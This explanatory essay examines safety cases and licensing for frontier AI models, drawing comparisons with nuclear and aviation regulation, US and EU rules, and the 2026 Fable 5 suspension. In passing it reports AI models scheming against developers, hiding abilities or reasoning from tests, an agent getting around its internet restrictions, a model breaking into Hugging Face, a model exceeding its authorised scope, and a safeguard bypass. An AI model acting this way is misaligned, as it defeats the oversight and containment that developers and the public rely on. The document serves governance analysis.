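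Her proposed domain for AI covers the application, the people involved, how data and commands reach the system, the groups it might treat unfairly, and the assets it could damage. A hospital that wanted a model to summarise patients' notes would state who reads the summaries, which records the model can access and whether it can change them. Assessors could then ask what happens if a summary leaves out an allergy, a question that makes no sense for the model in general.

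She also objects to treating safety as alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. For her, alignment is a requirement like any other, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. One of her examples is a driverless car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement must stop it forcing other drivers to brake or swerve sharply when it changes lanes. The Boeing 737 MAX supports her distinction, because its software did what its specification required.

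Khlaaf's approach suits products with a settled purpose, but it is less suited to the dangers that led developers to set capability thresholds. Describing a chatbot as a homework helper does not stop someone from asking it how to attack a power grid. California can take a car off the road if it leaves its permitted area, but a written description of a model's purpose does not restrict how people use it. The developer would have to enforce the domain by limiting who can use the model, what tools it has and which subjects it will discuss. It would then need evidence that those limits hold against attackers, which is the same problem as with the misuse filter.

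Some dangers also arise before the model has any customers, as the Hugging Face breach showed. During training, the domain is the sealed computer system in which the developer runs the model, and the important question is whether the model can escape it.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring limits on a dangerous model wherever people use it, and a separate assessment of each safety-critical product built on it. The model's own assessment would then be used in each product's assessment, as a pressure sensor's certificate is used in a plant's. Khlaaf's framework would not supply the missing numbers for the likelihood of each harm, which she leaves outside her paper's scope and calls an open problem.

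### Safety cases for AI models

A safety case can do without a failure rate for every claim, which makes it attractive for AI. Buhl and colleagues proposed the idea in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), where they say that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Such cases typically use three kinds of argument:

| Argument | Claim | How it can fail |
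|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the dangerous thing | The testers missed the ability, or the model hid it |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability | An attacker or the model finds a gap in them |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt harm | The model behaves differently outside tests |

Inability is the simplest of these claims to support, but developers can no longer make it once their models improve enough. A company whose model may have reached a critical level of cyber capability has to rely on control and alignment, for which the evidence is weaker, even though the model could do more harm.

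Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that much of this work uses the term "safety case" without the substance. They mainly object that AI safety cases usually start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one step. A proper case would begin before training and record the hazards, the choices the developer made to reduce them, the remaining risk and who accepted it.

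They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template puts test evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the tests support so broad a claim. Without that reasoning, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made, as happened with the Nimrod.

Their own example starts from the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophe. It covers two hazards, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its developers, and includes controls in development, deployment and later use. For weapons, the developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse. Because refusal training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The example shows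 how the parts should connect, but it draws on published research and does not assess a particular model.

They cite a result by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, as an implicit argument of this kind. Training of the same sort cut scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, from over 10% to under 1%. Even if this reduction held in real use, it would be comparable only to SIL 1.

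Defenders of the existing work can reply that Buhl and colleagues do discuss development, if briefly, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. AI developers also have a reason to rely heavily on tests of the finished model. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. An engine designer, by contrast, can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, so a record of careful design choices proves less about a model than about an engine. The record is still useful because it can show whether the developer rewarded the wrong behaviour or ignored a warning.

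Other critics doubt the whole method. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that building a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This does not address the objection about reasoning, because it does not remove the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about.

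#### How safe is safe enough?

British safety law requires precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this rule could help with AI, where even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite. But if the loss is infinite, no precaution is too expensive, and the rule would forbid every release. The rule is usable only if somebody first puts a finite value on the loss. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the fixed risk limits that accompany the rule in British nuclear regulation.

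Lee and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead argue that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. This works for their case study, an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, because officials can compare it with the existing process. The argument is riskier for frontier models. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken standards together if they measure their risk against competitors. Even if each increase looks small, allowing every new model 10% more risk than the last means the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten models.

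### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, a week after the agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI agreed with part of the critics' argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

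The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own containment to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter. A monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. The guidelines do not cover using a model inside the company or releasing it to customers.

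The commentator thezvi replied that carrying this out fully would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice, but was unsure it would be enough. The list resembles the production excellence half of ONR's two-part test, since it describes good work by the developer. It includes no reliability requirement for the monitor and no standard for how much evidence would justify continuing a run.

By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. It had also engaged four outside organisations to examine its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning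 would reveal it. These claims are specific enough for an outsider to challenge, but they are not independent of one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, the absence of observed attempts is much weaker evidence, so most of the case depends on the claim that a model's reasoning would reveal subversion.

A safety case for a training run also has to cover a model that does not exist yet. The developer can inspect the containment, the monitors and the training tasks in advance, but can only predict what the model will be able to do in a month. British nuclear regulators had a similar problem with the EPR's unfinished software, and required the tests before the operator could raise the reactor's power. An AI developer could stop at fixed points in the run, test the partly trained model and compare the results with limits written down beforehand. It would have to set those limits low enough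 for the containment to hold until the next stop, even if the model improved faster than expected.

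## Who can stop a frontier AI model, and on what grounds

OpenAI writes its own safety cases for training and decides whether they are good enough. A nuclear operator can't make that decision alone, because an outside regulator can refuse to let it start the reactor. How close an arrangement for AI comes to nuclear licensing depends on who decides, by what published criterion, on whose evidence, with what power to refuse or attach conditions, and what happens when the model changes. The United States had no licensing law for AI models in 2026, but in June its government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a release.

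### A voluntary review

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and cybersecurity. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", and they can help select those partners. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

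The NSA's director decides only how powerful a model is, much as developers do when they apply their own capability thresholds. The order gives nobody the job of deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, or the power to block its release. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, the definition was too narrow, or the review was too short. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

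The administration finished the detailed framework by early August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

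Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them. But this doesn't justify hiding the pass mark or the name of the person who applies it. Britain's nuclear inspectorate published what it wanted from Sizewell B's software without publishing the software.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable is a version of a more powerful model, Mythos 5, with safeguards that stop it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

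Two days later, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, reportedly told the White House that users might be able to get round the safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and finally gave it 90 minutes to do so.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones among so many users, so it switched off both models for everyone.

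Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this particular power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use the models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access.

#### The reasons on each side

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A senior official blamed the restrictions on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI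 models* (2026).

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. This had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Before release, the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal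 jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass was enough for a recall, no company could release a new model.

Anthropic is right that a rule that allows no bypasses would be unworkable. It would be like requiring a shutdown system to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of zero. A usable criterion would have to specify what a bypass must unlock to count and how much effort an attacker should need to find it.

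But the company's evidence does not show that Fable was safe. One demonstration on one program doesn't establish what the same request would produce on a harder target. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in calling the results minor, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. The government has not published its evidence, so nobody else can tell whether it stopped a serious danger or overreacted.

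#### The return of the models

On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned to the public the next day, while Mythos stayed restricted to vetted organisations.

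Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had pledged to address security risks and work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what technical changes had secured the approval.

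When the Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX fly again, it listed each change to the software, and any engineer could see how the changes addressed the cause of the crashes. By contrast, other AI developers could not learn from the Fable decision what their own models would need.

### GPT-5.6 and the Astra models

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 without receiving a public order. On 26 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would first offer the model to selected partners the administration had approved, and that it was doing so at the government's request. OpenAI added that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default".

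Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made the best-known criticism of these decisions in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that the order had created a licensing system in practice and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the officials who ran it. He expected them to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard.

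That prediction was too pessimistic, because Fable returned within days. But the main charge remains unanswered, since the government never said which requirement Anthropic had met. Ball agrees with the government that the risks are serious but doubts that it had the staff to assess them. When Congress asked Kessler who had assessed the models, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to lead the centre, then dismissed him within days, and the centre's other staff were reportedly under an order to stop work for much of this period.

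In September, OpenAI itself decided how to release GPT-6 Astra, which it had classed as its first model with critical cyber capabilities. It began with a limited group of organisations, then planned a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios. Altman said OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the government's review, which he called "productive".

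Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Commerce Secretary | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI | OpenAI |
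| Published criterion | None | None | OpenAI's capability threshold, with no numerical limit on risk | None |
| Evidence | A reported bypass and an unpublished government assessment | Not public | OpenAI's tests and a confidential government review | OpenAI's internal tests |
| Result | Withdrawal, then return after undertakings | Preview for approved partners | Staged release, with cyber capabilities restricted | No public release |

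The GPT-6.1 decision is encouraging because OpenAI gave up an early release over the model's behaviour in the company's own tests. But the decision binds nobody else, and OpenAI can reverse it. A company short of money, or afraid of losing to a rival, might interpret the same test results more leniently.

The government's review is formally voluntary, but companies have reason to take part. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The government cannot refuse a model through the review itself. It can do so under the export rules, but those were not written to judge whether a model is safe.

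The government has not said publicly whether a developer should start a new review after retraining a model, giving it new tools or loosening its filter. Lutnick's letter covered the Mythos and Fable models by name.

### Disclosure, audit and recall

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of any AI law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, test the models against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines for disobeying can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

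Even so, nobody needs the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission has to find a problem and justify acting on it, whereas a reactor operator has to justify starting up. The Act also does not state how large a risk warrants a recall.

American states rely on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the three main laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee these developers, and a university centre will independently evaluate advanced models and help review the frameworks.

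Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

| Arrangement | Approval before release | Main power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Disclosure and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation |
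| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | Disclosure, incident reports and audit |
| US executive order | Not required | Voluntary review |
| US export controls | A licence for foreign users, if the Commerce Department demands one | Criminal and civil penalties for supplying the model without the licence |

None of the three state acts requires a company to have an official accept its evidence before it releases a model. The financial penalties are also small. New York can charge up to $3 million for a repeated violation, which is at most 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company its act covers.

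An audit is stronger than disclosure because somebody checks whether the company did what it promised. But a company can pass by following a weak safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that every developer's policy was vague about how much risk the developer would accept, so auditors may have little to measure a model against.

These laws could still help a future licensing body. To set a sensible acceptance criterion, the body would need to know how often safeguards fail. Compulsory incident reports will supply some of those figures, though they may come too late to help the people harmed by the first serious incident.

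### Proposals for a gate

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Under the June policy paper behind the bill, the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind the bill lists would have 72 hours to tell the department.

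The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

This answers most of Ball's complaint, because the bill names the decision-maker and states a criterion. But the criterion, as Baker Botts reports it, specifies the size of the harm and not its probability. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage (an expected loss of $20 million), and another has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $2 trillion (an expected loss of $2 million). A judge would have to decide whether either chance is high enough to count as a foreseeable, near-term risk.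 Nuclear regulators avoid this difficulty by setting a tolerable frequency for each size of accident.

The bill also puts the burden of proof on the government, so a model goes on sale if nobody knows whether it is dangerous. In June, this would have protected Anthropic, which drafted the bill, because the evidence against Fable seems to have been a single demonstration. Much like Boscombe Down with the Chinook, expert evaluators could raise an alarm, but someone else would have to act on it.

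American courts might require something similar. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before release only if the censor acted quickly, carried the burden of proof and went to court to enforce a refusal. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model deserves the same protection as releasing a film.

#### An agency or a standards body

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a government agency modeled on aviation regulators. The agency would decide whether to approve a model before its release, so the developer would have to produce the evidence. It would also have to decide how closely to examine a modified version of an approved design, a problem the 737 MAX exposed. AI developers change their models far more often than aircraft makers change their designs, so the agency would need rules about which changes require a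 new approval. The change control plans for American medical devices would be a good starting point.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body that the industry would pay for. EDF and AREVA paid for ONR's assessment of the EPR, so industry funding is not a problem in itself, but it becomes one if the companies can also choose the assessors, cut their budget or switch to another body.

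Before the events of June, Ball had proposed a middle course in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies would certify developers under government supervision. Joining would be optional, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This protection would give companies a strong reason to join, but it would also remove one of their reasons for going beyond the certifier's standard. Certifiers competing for customers might also be tempted to lower that standard, so the scheme would depend on how firmly the government supervised them.

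#### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, proposes hazard levels modelled on nuclear safety and biosafety. Biological laboratories have four levels of containment. At level 1, staff can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola and requires filtered air and either sealed suits or sealed cabinets. The level depends on how dangerous the organism is and what the staff plan to do with it.

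Levels of this kind would suit frontier AI in one important respect. A laboratory needs containment before work begins, so a similar scheme could cover training and internal use as well as release. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit both development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can verify.

Choosing a containment level before training is difficult because a developer discovers many of a model's abilities only afterwards, whereas a laboratory usually knows which virus it is storing. The cautious rule would be to assign a level based on the planned size of the training run and let the developer apply for a lower one after testing. Another weakness, which safety integrity levels share, is that containment levels prescribe precautions without establishing how often those precautions fail.

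#### What Congress could pass

Several bills in Congress would require audits, evaluations before release or a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November. The elections that month improved their chances. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and thinks an AI bill could reach the 60 votes it needs to avoid a filibuster.

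But President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to get those votes without weakening the bill until it was of little use, though narrower measures such as mandatory incident reports might attract enough support from both parties. A federal law requiring approval before release is therefore unlikely while Trump is president.

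### The case against licensing

#### Too many uses

A general-purpose model has no single use for a regulator to check. Critics of rules for models would prefer to regulate each use, which would leave developers free to experiment without licences. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest regulating the developer as an organisation instead of the model or its uses.

Licensing AI developers would resemble nuclear practice, where the operator holds the site licence and its conditions continue to apply when the equipment changes. A developer's licence could require secure computers, competent safety staff and honest incident reports without anyone having to predict every use of a model. But a good organisation can still build a dangerous model, so the licence would also need hold points for models above a certain capability.

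#### Concentrated power

Ball fears that restricted access will leave the most capable models to governments and large companies, which already have the most power. Licensing also gives officials a way to punish a company. In March 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Three months later, the same administration decided when Anthropic could sell its best models.

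The government says it acted because of the risks, and no public evidence shows otherwise. But without a published criterion, nobody can rule out retaliation. The best protection is a law that makes officials give written reasons and lets a court review them. Members of both parties raised related concerns at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected to policy made through private letters to single companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

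#### Slow reviews

According to Ball, developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model earned the same amount each day for six months and then very little, a 30-day review that began when the model was ready would cost the developer a sixth of that income. On the same assumption, Fable's suspension, which lasted about 19 days, cost about a tenth.

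The loss would be smaller if the review overlapped with the developer's own final tests. It would also be smaller if every competitor faced the same delay, because each model would then stay at the frontier for longer. Reviews are most damaging when they are unpredictable or affect only some companies, as in June.

A harder problem is that some evidence comes only from use. Ball argues that Anthropic needed large numbers of real users to learn where Fable's safeguards were too strict or too weak. A limited release to 100 vetted organisations can supply part of this evidence, mainly whether the safeguards interfere with honest work. Those organisations are unlikely to behave like criminals, so the developer also has to pay skilled people to attack the model.

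#### Protection for large firms

A licence costs a small company proportionally more. A $10 million assessment would take 2% of the annual revenue of a company earning $500 million, and all the revenue of one earning $10 million. Lawmakers have responded by exempting smaller developers, as in New York and in Anthropic's bill.

However, a company's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its model is. A small company might build on somebody else's model and produce one that is just as capable. A threshold based on capability would cover that model, and the government could pay for the assessment if the company could not.

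#### Foreign and open-weight models

A national licence does not bind a developer in another country. Critics of the Fable suspension said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run it, and no regulator can recall the copies.

A decision before release matters more for open-weight models, because there won't be another chance to stop them. Even then, a refusal may only delay the danger. If a foreign developer will publish an equally capable model in eight months, refusing a domestic one can prevent at most eight months of misuse. The refusal achieves much less if nobody uses the delay to repair weaknesses. When Anthropic restricted an earlier version of Mythos in April, it gave selected companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls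 Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

#### Danger before release

A licence to sell a model does not prevent harm the model causes before its release, as when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. The American review has the same gap because it begins shortly before a developer shares its model with others, when the company's own staff may already have used it for months.

This is a strong objection to a gate only at release, but it supports earlier gates. A regulator could require the developer to show that its containment works before a large training run begins, and again before staff give the model access to the company's code or the internet. Inspectors would need to work inside the company, with access to its logs, because there would be no customers to notice a failure. They would also need the power to pause a run. OpenAI has already chosen to pause training, so a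 pause is technically possible, but no regulator has clear authority under current American law to order one.
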